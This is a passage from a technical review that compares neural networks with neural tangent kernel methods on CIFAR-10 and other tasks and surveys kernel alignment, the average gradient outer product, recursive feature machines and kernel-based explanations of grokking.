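The constant-kernel model starts with an output of about 1 on (1, 1) and has to lower it by about 2. It splits the correction equally between the cues, which cancels its learned response to the first cue and puts almost all of the response on the irrelevant one. If the label in the second task were 1, the same model would do very well, because its old function would already be right. The network with learned features retains the information that the first cue matters, and it performs equally well with either label.

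Yang and Hu's theorems partly support both sides. In a fixed-kernel limit, training on a first task gives no benefit on a second if a new output layer replaces the old one, even when all the layers are then trained on the second task. If the old output layer stays in place, the starting function carries over, as the commenter had said. He mentioned a study in which transfer with a tangent kernel seemed to work, but the post's writer found that the researchers had first trained the network in the ordinary way and then taken its kernel, so the transfer used a learned kernel. After hearing of measurements in which networks outperformed their initial kernels, the commenter moved moderately towards the writer's view.

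A commenter on *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* objected that a theory of how networks generalize may not need to mention features at all. A Bayesian learner multiplies its prior by the likelihood of the data, and Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that favours hypotheses with short programs, has no hidden units that could learn features. The commenter argued that a prior that gave the same predictions as trained networks would be a useful account of generalization, and that the infinite-width NTK might be an approximation to it. The person who replied thought any such prior would have to explain feature learning, at least implicitly. Networks develop units that detect things like dogs' noses, and these units help when a network moves to a related task, so it would be a strange coincidence if they were useless for the original task.

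We can check the objection in one case, Laurent and colleagues' artificial sentences. Suppose a Bayesian learner starts by treating every division of the vocabulary into concepts, and every choice of sequences, as equally likely. No method can beat this learner on average over those tasks, so it must do at least as well as the network's 99.8%, even though it has no hidden units. A good enough prior can therefore replace feature learning in the explanation.

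But this prior is very different from the one in the kernel theorems. The best fixed kernel for these tasks also averages over every division of the vocabulary, but it does so before training, and it gets 0.7% right. The Bayesian learner averages after the training sentences have ruled out most divisions, so the similarity it assigns to butter and cheese depends on the training labels. Under a Gaussian prior with a fixed kernel, the similarities stay the same whatever the labels are.

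## Experiments comparing networks with kernel methods

Theory shows that training can change a network's kernel, and experiments measure how much this matters on real data. Researchers train a network, fit a kernel machine to the same examples, and compare the two on new ones. The outcome depends heavily on whether they use the infinite-width NTK, a finite network's tangent kernel at its random starting weights (the initial kernel), or its tangent kernel after training (the final kernel).

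### The infinite-width NTK on small photographs

Arora and colleagues found an efficient way to compute the exact infinite-width NTK of a convolutional network and applied the kernel to all of CIFAR-10. They compared it with finite networks with 1,024 filters per layer. Both used the squared loss, and neither used common refinements such as adding altered copies of the training images.

| Layers | Network without pooling | Its infinite-width NTK | Network with pooling | Its infinite-width NTK |
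|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The kernels were more accurate than the shallowest networks and less accurate than the deep ones. Pooling raised the kernels' accuracy by 6 to 13 points, usually more than the gap between a kernel and its network. So these networks suit photographs in good part because of their architecture, and a kernel fixed before training has the same benefit.

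*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz et al., 2020) reports a wider set of comparisons on CIFAR-10. Fully connected networks with three layers of 2,048 units reached 46 to 48% accuracy, compared with 58% for the infinite-width NTK. Convolutional networks without pooling reached 57 to 61%, compared with 67% for the kernel. With pooling, the networks did better than the kernel, reaching 80 to 81% compared with 77%.

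Averaging the outputs of 64 fully connected networks with different starting weights raised their accuracy to about 58%, matching the kernel's. Most of their deficit therefore came from random variation due to the starting weights. The same averaging raised the networks with pooling to about 84 or 85%, widening their lead over their kernel.

Training settings also changed the ranking. Combining a penalty on large weights, early stopping and a larger learning rate raised the accuracy of one convolutional network without pooling from 60.7% to 77.5%, while the kernel stayed at 67%. These settings weaken the correspondence between the network and the kernel.

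The kernels could also be improved. Reducing the correlations between pixels before training brought the kernel with pooling to 83%, within 1 or 2 points of the network. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) reports 89% on CIFAR-10, matching AlexNet, a landmark image network from 2012. That result used the output kernel, which corresponds to training only the last layer, together with local averaging over image positions and mirrored copies of the training images. Lee and colleagues also found that the output kernel was usually more accurate than the NTK, even though it describes less of the training process. This weakens the argument that the NTK's accuracy is evidence that it describes full training.

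With very few examples, fixed kernels can beat good networks. In *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019), the convolutional NTK was 1 to 3 percentage points more accurate than ResNet-34, a standard image network, when both were trained on 10 to 640 CIFAR-10 images. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and varied the size of the training set. When networks did much better than their linearized versions, it was mostly with larger training sets. Their explanation is that a network can fit a few examples without moving far from its starting weights, so its initial kernel remains a good approximation.

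### Networks of ordinary width

The infinite-width NTK corresponds to a network nobody can train, so a gap in accuracy between it and a finite network might come from the infinite width itself. *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (Samarin, Roth and Belius, 2020) instead compared two well-known image networks, LeNet (about 60,000 parameters) and AlexNet (about 60 million), with their own linearizations at the starting weights. A linearized network keeps its initial kernel throughout training.

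| Network and data | Network | Linearized network | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 99.2% | 93.2% | 6.0 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 42.3% | 20.2 |
| AlexNet, ten kinds of snake | 53.8% | 35.2% | 18.6 |
| LeNet, 60 times wider, digits | 99.4% | 98.9% | 0.5 |
| LeNet, 60 times wider, CIFAR-10 | 78.8% | 65.6% | 13.2 |
| AlexNet, 4 times wider, snakes | 57.0% | 39.2% | 17.8 |

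The snake pictures come from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The gap is much larger for photographs than for digits, but it is slightly smaller for snakes than for CIFAR-10, so it does not keep growing as the task gets harder. Each result comes from a single run, and the snake test set has only 500 images.

Some of the gap may arise because the linearized networks had too few parameters or hadn't finished training, rather than because of the similarity they use. The linearized LeNet classified only 42.9% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly. It has about 60,000 parameters and 500,000 target values to match (ten for each of 50,000 images), so it cannot fit arbitrary labels. The widened versions had plenty of parameters but still fitted slowly, because many of their gradient features were nearly duplicates. Lee and colleagues also found that a linearized network with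 pooling trained slowly. After more than 10 million steps, it reached about 70% test accuracy, less than either the ordinary network or the exact infinite-width NTK.

Samarin and colleagues also tracked LeNet's outputs on individual validation images as it learned to recognize digits. The network and its linearization diverged immediately at ordinary width but stayed closer together in wider versions. Comparing outputs is a stricter test than comparing accuracy, because two outputs can be far apart and still give the same label.

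### How fast the error falls with more data

One method can be more accurate than another with few training examples but less accurate with many. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore compared how quickly methods improve with more data. For many methods, the test error falls roughly as n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples. A larger β means that each doubling of the data removes a larger share of the error.

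The main task was to tell dogs from horses in a large set of artificially generated images resembling CIFAR-10. The network was a small convolutional one with 64 filters in its first layer, and both kernels used the same loss and optimizer settings as the network.

| Model | β | Factor by which the data must grow to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 10 |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 |
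| Initial kernel | 0.185 | 42 |

The last column is 2^(1/β). A gap of a few points on a small dataset can therefore become a large difference in how much data each method needs. The network stayed ahead when the researchers changed its width, trained it without momentum, or used all the examples at every step. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowered the network's β only to 0.262.

Vyas and his co-authors then fixed the training set at 4,000 images and widened the network. Its test error first fell and then rose towards that of the infinite-width NTK. The theorems imply this if the kernel is the worse learner, because a wide enough network must match it. The widths in common use are apparently far from the infinite-width limit. The effect was stronger on a second task, deciding whether a photographed house number digit is odd or even. They do not claim that the effect holds for every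 dataset, and both tasks have only two classes and small images.

### Kernels taken during and after training

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) asked how long a network must train before its kernel becomes good. They trained ResNet-20, a residual network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. After a chosen number of epochs (passes through the training data), they replaced the network with its linearization at the current weights and trained only the linearization from then on.

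Linearizing after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the test error of linearizing at the start. Linearizing somewhere between epochs 30 and 90 gave about the same error as 200 epochs of ordinary training. The kernel changed quickly in the first few epochs, then more slowly but at a steady rate. Large learning rates do not fully explain why early linearization did worse than ordinary training. An ordinary network switched to a very low learning rate in the first few epochs still did better than a network linearized at the same point.

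This procedure leaves the kernel's contribution unclear, because the linearized network starts from the function the network has already learned. Linearizing a fully trained network would match its accuracy without any further learning. Long (2021), in *Properties of the After Kernel*, avoids this problem by discarding the network's outputs and using only its kernel to fit a new support vector machine, which must separate all the training examples with the widest possible margin. He tested this on distinguishing the digits 3 and 8, the digits 5 and 6, and cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, and averaged the results over ten runs.

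A few epochs of training made the kernel much better for fully connected networks on digits and for a convolutional network on cats and dogs. For the convolutional network on digits, the initial kernel was already good, which left less room for improvement. During much of training, the support vector machine made fewer test errors than the network whose kernel it used, though the network eventually caught up. Long interprets this to mean that the network's features largely settled early, and that most of training then went into fitting a linear model to them. In silent alignment, too, the kernel takes shape before the function does. Larger learning rates also gave better kernels, even when Long trained every network to the same training error.

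Vyas and colleagues dispute that the kernel's improvement slows down after an early phase. They measured the test error of kernels from different points in training and plotted it against time, with both axes logarithmic. The error stayed almost constant for the first half epoch, then fell along a straight line until the measurements ended at epoch 32. An error that halves whenever the training time quadruples, for example, forms a straight line on such a plot. On an ordinary plot, the same error drops steeply from epoch 1 to epoch 4 and then seems to level off, although it halves again between epochs 4 and 16. Vyas and colleagues consider their results compatible with the earlier measurements, so the disagreement is mostly about which scale to use. On either scale, the later epochs still change which inputs the network treats as similar.

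They also tested how much data the kernel itself needs. A kernel taken from a network trained on n examples and refitted to n examples, either the original ones or fresh ones, was about as accurate as the network. But a kernel taken once and kept fixed as the data grew did not improve as much as the network did. Kernels from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 images had β of about 0.10, lower than the initial kernel's 0.185.

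This makes sense if the final kernel already contains most of what the earlier labels taught the network, so that further examples add little. An extreme case shows how complete this can be. Let g(x) be the output of a trained classifier, and take the kernel K(x, x′) = g(x)g(x′). Kernel regression on a single example x₁ with label y₁ then gives

f(x) = y₁ g(x)/g(x₁)

If the classifier is right about x₁, this function assigns the same label as g to every input. The kernel already contained all the information about the task, even though the kernel machine was trained on only one example. When a final kernel reproduces a network's accuracy, this shows that the network's gradients carry what it learned, but not that a kernel method could have learned the task from the labels without the network.

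### When a fixed kernel does better

Ortiz-Jiménez and his co-authors replaced the usual label of each CIFAR-10 image with the sign, at that image, of an eigenfunction of a network's initial kernel. On the tasks they made this way, the linearized networks were clearly more accurate than the networks themselves.

The initial kernel still predicted which tasks the networks would find hard. Both kinds of model did worse on eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues, and the ordinary networks also took longer to learn them. For labels of other kinds, the researchers used kernel alignment, a score for how well a kernel's similarities match those of the labels. If f gives the labels, it is

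α(f) = average of f(x) K(x, x′) f(x′) over pairs of inputs

With labels of ±1, a pair of inputs adds its similarity to the alignment when the labels agree and subtracts it when they differ. In the two-cue model with a = 2, b = 1 and all four inputs equally likely, the alignment is 4 for the category x₁ and 1 for the category x₂.

In another series of tasks, each label depended on which side of a flat boundary the input fell. Convolutional networks again did better on the tasks with higher alignment, but this time they were far more accurate than their linearizations. So alignment with the initial kernel can predict which tasks are harder without predicting whether the network or its linearization will do better.

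To see why the networks did worse than the kernel methods on the eigenfunction tasks, the researchers trained ResNet-18 on labels from the 400th eigenfunction and fitted a new linear model with its final kernel. This model fitted the training labels much faster than one with the initial kernel, but it was much less accurate on test images, about as inaccurate as the network itself. Within a few epochs, the kernel had changed in a way that suited the training labels but did not carry over to new images. On the ordinary division of CIFAR-10 into two groups of classes, changes in the kernel during training greatly improved some networks.

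The labels were chosen to favour the initial kernel, so I would not generalise much from this result. Still, it refutes the idea that adapting the kernel to the labels always helps. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest asking which properties of standard tasks let networks adapt to them so well.

### What equal accuracy leaves open

Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can agree on every case or disagree on as many as 20%. With ten classes and independent errors, they would disagree on about 19%. Fort and colleagues compare pairs of trained networks against this last number. They copied a network partway through training and continued training the copies with different random batches. Copies made in the first few epochs ended up disagreeing more often than copies made later.

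A fair standard would therefore be that a kernel's predictions differ from a network's no more often than predictions from two training runs of that network differ from each other. A kernel that meets this standard reproduces what the architecture and data determine, though perhaps not the effects of chance in a single run.

Even if a network and a kernel method agreed on every test image, they could still differ on cases unlike those images. The two-cue models, for example, differ only when the cues conflict.

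Lee and his co-authors found a difference of this sort by shifting test images sideways. A wide convolutional network without pooling lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, even though applying the same filters everywhere might be expected to help with shifts. This matches the infinite-width limit, where sharing filters across positions makes no difference to the predictions unless pooling follows. A narrower version of the network, trained with a penalty on large weights, lost accuracy much more slowly.

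### Work from 2025 and 2026

Many of the comparisons above use the squared loss, but classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, under which outputs can keep growing. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (Yu, Tian and Chen, 2025) proves that the kernel approximation then fails over long training. However wide a finite network is, its tangent kernel eventually moves away from the infinite-width NTK. If the kernel stayed close, with its smallest eigenvalue on the training inputs above some positive number, the weights would grow without limit, which is incompatible with a nearly constant kernel. Experiments on synthetic data and handwritten digits agreed with the theorem.

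*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) shows that two common practices, penalizing the weights and label smoothing, can prevent the divergence. Label smoothing replaces a target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one that a finite output can reach. In a four-layer network trained to tell odd digits from even ones, the kernel diverged under plain cross-entropy. With a weight penalty of strength 0.01, it stayed almost constant, even at fairly small widths. Whether a classifier behaves like a fixed kernel machine thus depends on its loss and penalties as well as its width.

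Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE*, drop the network's own predictions and train the tangent kernel directly. They use kernel regression with a penalty z, which keeps it from fitting the labels exactly, and adjust the network's weights by gradient descent to minimise an estimate of the test error:

KARE = (1/n) yᵀ(K/n + zI)⁻² y / [(1/n) tr (K/n + zI)⁻¹]²

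K is the table of similarities between the n training inputs, I is the identity matrix, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. After cancelling factors of z, the estimate is the mean squared training error divided by s², where 1 − s measures how flexibly the regression fits arbitrary labels. If one kernel has a training error of 0.01 and s = 0.1, and another has an error of 0.04 and s = 0.5, their estimated errors on new cases are 1 and 0.16. The second kernel should therefore do better on new cases, although it fits the training data less well.

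In simulations with 1,000 training examples and a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, the directly trained kernel had the lowest error in every setting. The final kernel of an ordinary network came next, followed by the network itself. The directly trained kernel also did best on handwritten digits and on particle-physics data, again with 1,000 examples. Adding the ordinary network's output to a regression with its final kernel gave worse predictions than regression with the kernel alone.

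These results suggest that, at least on tasks this small, a network doesn't need its own output function to predict well once it has a good kernel. Schwab and colleagues tested hidden layers of at most 128 units on the digits and physics data. Their method compares every pair of training examples, which takes a lot of computation on large datasets. The kernel also has as many adjustable parameters as the network it comes from, so its success is not evidence that a similarity chosen before seeing the labels would work.

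## Measurements of what trained networks treat as similar

Researchers also examine the kernel, because accuracy alone doesn't show which inputs a network treats as similar. The simplest check is whether inputs with the same label have high similarity under the kernel.

### Agreement between a kernel and the labels

The alignment score that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used doubles when the kernel doubles, so comparing different kernels requires a normalized version. Let K be the table of similarities between a set of inputs, and let Y be a table of the same size, with 1 for every pair in the same class and 0 for every other pair. After shifting both tables so that each row and column averages zero, the score is

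A = Σ KᵢⱼYᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Yᵢⱼ²)

The score equals 1 when the two tables are proportional. In the two-cue model with all four inputs, the score for the category x₁ is 0.97 when a = 2 and b = 1, and 0.24 when a = 1 and b = 2. On the two training examples alone, the score is 1 for both settings. A perfect score on training data therefore does not determine what a network will do when the cues conflict.

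*A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Canatar and Pehlevan, 2022) measured kernel alignment in 36 small residual-style networks that had all reached at least 95% training accuracy on CIFAR-10. For each of ten layers, the kernel was the dot product of two images' activations. Its alignment with the labels rose from early to late layers, while its alignment with the raw pixels fell.

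The networks' test accuracy ranged from 58.2% to 94.7%, and last-layer alignment on the training images correlated only moderately with it (0.53). One network had almost perfect alignment in its last two layers on the training images but a test accuracy of 75.2%. The correlation was 0.85 for alignment on test images, and 0.92 when that alignment was averaged over all the layers.

Canatar and Pehlevan also tracked the tangent kernel of a network with four hidden layers as it learned 10,000 handwritten digits. The kernel's alignment with the labels increased during training, and its large eigenvalues became concentrated on a few patterns, about as many as there are classes. Kharel and colleagues found a similar compression of the gradient features in regression tasks. The theory of silent alignment predicts this increase in alignment in simpler networks.

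### Which changes to the input matter

Alignment measures whether a kernel separates the classes, but not which parts of the input it uses to do so. For that, researchers use the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. It takes derivatives with respect to the input, whereas the tangent kernel takes them with respect to the parameters:

G = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓf(xᵢ) ∇ₓf(xᵢ)ᵀ

G has one row and one column for each input coordinate. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) explains that each diagonal entry is the average squared derivative of the output with respect to one coordinate, so coordinates that strongly affect the output have large entries. For the function 0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂, the diagonal entries are 0.64 and 0.04.

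In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) proposed that for a layer with weights W in a trained network, WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP with respect to that layer's input. They called this the Neural Feature Ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess about the form of a solution). Later versions allow WᵀW to be proportional to a power of the AGOP. The layer turns its input h into Wh, so the dot product of two such results is hᵀWᵀWh′. The matrix WᵀW therefore defines a kernel on the layer's inputs and determines which of them the layer treats as similar.

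Across 121 classification tasks with tabular data, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85 in trained networks with five hidden layers. In four tasks on photographs of faces, such as detecting neckties, the correlation in the first layer was at least 0.97.

The matrix can reveal that a network relies on unexpected cues. A network that detected lipstick with 90.8% accuracy relied on pixels around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered its accuracy by 3.7 points, while replacing the eyes in the same way lowered it by 27.2 points. Another network, trained to distinguish trucks from planes in pictures where the colour of a small star in the corner indicated the class, used only the star.

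*Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks*, the version published in *Science* in 2024, extends the evidence to convolutional and recurrent networks and to language models. Co-author Mikhail Belkin said in UC San Diego's *How do neural networks learn* that the mechanism explains "at least some" of how networks pay attention selectively.

### Kernel machines that learn features

The AGOP exists for any differentiable model, including a kernel machine. Radhakrishnan and his co-authors used this to build the recursive feature machine (RFM). Its kernel contains an adjustable matrix M:

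K_M(x, x′) = exp(−γ √((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)))

The constant γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Set M to the identity matrix, so that every input coordinate counts equally.
2. Fit the training labels by kernel regression with K_M.
3. Compute the AGOP of the fitted function on the training inputs.
4. Replace M with this matrix, or a power of it, and go back to step 2.

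We can see the effect of the repetition by training the kernel m₁x₁x₁′ + m₂x₂x₂′ on the single example (2, 1) with label 1 and keeping only the diagonal of the AGOP.

| Round | m₁ : m₂ | Fitted function | Output on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 : 1 | 0.400x₁ + 0.200x₂ | 0.200 |
| 2 | 4 : 1 | 0.471x₁ + 0.059x₂ | 0.059 |
| 3 | 64 : 1 | 0.498x₁ + 0.004x₂ | 0.004 |

Each round fits the example perfectly. But a cue that starts out twice as strong soon accounts for almost the whole function, because the kernel gives more weight to whatever the previous fit relied on. Gradient descent also shifted the four-parameter network towards the stronger cue on this example.

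On the 121 tabular tasks, RFMs averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the same kernel without feature learning, 82.7% for the infinite-width NTK and 79.4% for neural networks. RFMs also learn features much like those that networks learn. In 12 tasks on faces, the correlation between the leading direction of M and the leading direction of a trained network's first layer was above 0.99.

RFMs also show grokking, a sudden improvement on new cases long after a model has fitted its training data. The standard example is modular addition, where sums wrap around as on a clock. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained RFMs on addition modulo 61. The input has 61 positions for each of the two numbers, with a 1 marking the number's value and 0 everywhere else.

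This encoding makes a fixed kernel's similarity misleading. Two different pairs with the same sum never have the same number in the same place, so only pairs with different sums have overlapping codes.

The RFM fitted the training pairs exactly in every round. Its accuracy on new pairs stayed near zero for about eight rounds, then jumped to 100%, although M changed steadily throughout. In the final M, the entry linking a first number to a second depends only on their difference modulo 61, or in some cases only on their sum modulo 61. Ordinary kernel machines given random matrices with this structure learned the task easily. A kernel that gradually becomes suitable for the task is therefore enough to produce the sudden jump in accuracy, without a neural network or gradient descent.

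An RFM is a kernel machine in the strict sense, because its weights on the training examples do not depend on the new input. A model can therefore learn features and still be a kernel machine. The important difference is whether the kernel is fixed before training or shaped partly by the labels.

A learned kernel can still rely on a shortcut. On the pictures with stars, an RFM grokked by learning to detect the star, which was also in the test pictures, and its test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100%.

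Later work has extended recursive feature machines (RFMs). *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) describes a multi-layer version that alternates between reweighting the data and passing it through random, untrained layers. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) uses RFMs to find directions in a language model's activations that correspond to concepts, including concepts that depend on several directions. *K-Inverse-RFM* modifies the algorithm for mathematical tasks with corrupted training data, where the original RFM performs worse than neural networks.

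### Objections to the matching claim

Some of the match between weights and AGOP follows from the chain rule. The gradient with respect to a layer's input is Wᵀ times the gradient with respect to its output, so

G = WᵀBW

where B is the AGOP with respect to the layer's output. If the later layers respond equally to all directions, B is proportional to the identity and the match is exact for any W, trained or not. The most general theorem of Radhakrishnan and colleagues is of this kind. It allows arbitrary weights in the first layer and assumes random weights in infinitely wide later layers, so it doesn't show that training selects features by their influence. Beaglehole et al. (2024), in *Feature Learning as Alignment*, offer a better argument for a role of training. They trace the match to a correlation that remains after subtracting the starting weights, and prove that gradient descent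 produces the underlying alignment in certain high-dimensional settings.

The power of the AGOP that matches WᵀW also depends on the network. In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) prove that in a linear network with L layers and suitably balanced starting weights, WᵀW for the first layer equals G to the power 1/L throughout gradient flow. A chain of L equal weights w shows why. Its output is wᴸx, so G is w²ᴸ, while WᵀW is w², which is G to the power 1/L.

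For nonlinear networks, they give a counterexample in which no power works. The function is max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), with inputs spread equally over all four combinations of signs. A network with two ReLU units computes it with WᵀW equal to the identity, but the AGOP, G, has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.25 off it. G therefore has a nonzero entry linking the two coordinates, where WᵀW has a zero. Yet the Pearson correlation between the entries of the two matrices, the measure in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' experiments, is exactly 1, so a high correlation does not guarantee that the matrices match.

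Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, object that the ansatz has no derivation from first principles, and they propose a formula that does. Suppose training includes a penalty of strength λ on the squared weights and has converged. The pull of the penalty on each weight then exactly balances the pull of the loss, which gives

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ

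where hᵢ is the layer's input for training example i and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that input. The similarity that the layer has learned is again a sum over training examples.

They also built a case in which the ansatz fails badly. The target is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and almost every training input is (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input, only x₁ and x₂ affect the output, so they dominate the AGOP. But the network also has to fit x₃x₄ on rare inputs, which takes larger weights because that term's coefficient is 50 times as large. In a trained network, the cosine similarity with WᵀW was below 0.068 for the AGOP and 0.994 for the new formula.

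The new formula requires a weight penalty, and on CIFAR-10 it matched the weights poorly for most of training. It also holds at any point where training can converge, including one where the network has only memorized its data, so by itself it doesn't explain why a network learns useful features.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues agree that the ansatz usually works. For a common family of kernels, they show that both formulas sum the same terms over pairs of training examples but weight them differently. In modular addition, the two sets of weights were almost proportional. An RFM that uses their formula reached 85.2% on the tabular tasks, against 85.1% for the original in the same test. The ansatz is best seen as an approximation that works on most ordinary data. The RFM results do not depend on the ansatz, because the algorithm puts the AGOP into the kernel directly.

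### The tangent kernel of a network that adds

In modular addition, researchers know which features a trained network uses, so they can check whether its tangent kernel contains them. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) did this for a network with 512 hidden units that learned addition modulo 29 from 70% of the 841 possible pairs. The hidden units square their inputs. After grokking, the network represents each number by waves such as cos(2πka/29), with k from 1 to 14, and combines them into waves in a + b and a − b. The waves in a, b, a + b and a − b form four families, each with 28 patterns (14 cosines and 14 sines).

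The eigenvalues of the trained tangent kernel drop sharply after the first 56 and again after the next 56, and 56 is the size of two families. Lin scored how much of a family each group of eigenvectors contains, on a scale where 28 is perfect and random patterns get about 1.8. The first 56 eigenvectors scored 27.54 for the waves in a and also contained the waves in b. The next 56 scored 26.53 for the waves in a + b and also contained those in a − b.

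These matches are less specific than they sound, because the 28 waves in a + b can be combined into any function of the sum that averages zero. A kernel that contains all of them has therefore come to contain the labels. The waves in a − b are better evidence about the network's internal workings, because the difference is not part of the answer. They appear because squaring a sum of two waves produces their product, and cos A cos B is half the sum of cos(A + B) and cos(A − B).

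A one-layer transformer gave a sharper test because it uses only a few frequencies, which vary from run to run. In the run Lin analysed, they were k = 1 and k = 12. Lin computed a separate tangent kernel for each of several weight matrices. The five leading eigenvectors of each kernel contained almost all of the features at those two frequencies, scoring 3.86 to 3.97 out of 4, compared with about 0.1 for random patterns.

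In the first network, accuracy on new pairs rose from 0% to 100% between epochs 75 and 100. The match with the sum waves started small and grew smoothly until about the end of this transition, growing fastest near its beginning. The transformer showed the same pattern.

The waves in a and b, however, were already in the kernel before training. The part of the kernel that comes from the first layer's weights contains the factor x · x′, which is zero unless two pairs share a number in the same position. The encoding treats all 29 numbers alike, so shifting every number by the same amount leaves the untrained kernel almost unchanged. Waves are the eigenvectors of any kernel with this symmetry, as they were for inputs spread evenly around a circle. The waves therefore come from the architecture and the encoding, and only the dependence on a + b had to come from the labels.

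Lin then applied the method to Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, using 1,024 short passages from simple children's stories. Lin tried to recover grammatical features of the next word, such as being a noun or in the past tense. For each of the model's 18 layers, Lin computed the 25 leading eigenvectors of a tangent kernel restricted to one weight matrix and compared them with the 25 leading principal components of the layer's activations, which are the directions in which the activations vary most. Lin picked the best direction for each feature on half of the passages and tested it on the other half.

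| Feature of the next word | Tangent kernel | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Adverb | 0.838 | 0.789 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

Each score is the probability that the direction ranks a random passage with the feature above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The tangent kernel did better than principal components on every feature except third person, 13 of the 14. But it had an advantage because the features describe the word the model is about to predict, and the tangent kernel is built from gradients of the output. Principal components are computed without using any information about how the model uses its activations. Lin also notes that the results are correlational, since no experiment changed one of these directions to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

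### Grokking as a change of kernel

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain grokking as late feature learning. On their account, a network first fits the training data with something close to its initial kernel, which generalizes poorly. Its features change only later, and then performance on new cases improves. This requires an initial kernel that suits the task poorly, training that starts out lazy, and a training set large enough for the network to generalize eventually but not so large that it does so at once.

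Their main example is a two-layer network learning a purely quadratic target, ½(β · x)², from inputs with D coordinates. Each hidden unit computes h + εh²/2 from its input h. The initial kernel has eigenvalue 1/D for linear functions and only 2ε/D² for quadratic ones. With D = 100 and ε = 0.25, the linear eigenvalue is 200 times the quadratic one, and a network that kept this kernel would need on the order of 20,000 examples to learn the target. The network therefore first fits a linear function, which raises its test error. The error falls once the network's weights turn towards β.

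Chizat and colleagues showed that multiplying the output by a larger constant makes training lazier. Here it also lengthened the delay before the network generalized, and a small enough constant eliminated grokking. The same adjustment worked on handwritten digits and on a one-layer transformer learning modular addition. In another test, the labels were eigenvectors of the initial kernel. The network generalized immediately with the 1st eigenvector, grokked with the 70th and never generalized with the 100th.

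Earlier explanations attributed grokking to a penalty that gradually shrinks the weights. Kumar and colleagues found grokking without any penalty, in networks whose weights grew. They argue that large starting weights matter because such weights make training lazy. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) treats grokking as the result of a poor starting scale, which rescaling can fix. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), however, training quickly reaches the lazy solution and then drifts slowly among solutions that fit the data equally well, and a weight penalty can trigger or speed up the change. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) considers the causal role of weight size still unclear. Kumar and colleagues don't predict exactly how much data or time the transition takes.

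Lin's measurements fit this account fairly well, since the match with the sum waves grew fastest as the network began to generalize. Mallinar and colleagues' results support the claim that an unsuitable kernel becomes suitable, but also show that grokking can occur without a lazy phase of gradient descent.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) revise the account by asking why the later solution should be preferable when both fit the training data. Their answer uses the local learning coefficient, λ. Near a solution, the share of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. If the loss depends on two weights, λ is 1, and with ε = 0.0001 about 0.01% of nearby settings qualify. If only one of them matters, λ is 1/2 and about 1% qualify. When two solutions have the same training loss,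 a Bayesian learner with n examples favours the one with the lower λ by a factor of about n raised to the difference in λ. With 500 examples and a difference of 1, the factor is about 500.

They derive formulas for λ in two-layer networks with squared hidden units, for both lazy training and feature learning. They describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a higher λ to a generalizing one with a lower λ. In their experiments, estimates of λ from the training data tracked the onset of generalization. λ ranks the solutions, but when training moves between them depends on the optimizer. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) reports that a training penalty named GrokAlign cut the average time to grok a small logic task from 148 epochs to 97.

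## Experiments on inputs unlike the training data

Most of the experiments so far tested networks on new cases from the same source as the training data. A network can go wrong on less familiar inputs in three ways. Its kernel may assign an input almost no similarity to any training case. The kernel may instead assign it high similarity to training cases from another category. The network may also rank inputs correctly but produce the wrong values, for example by giving a larger input a larger output that is still far too small.

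### Straight lines beyond the data

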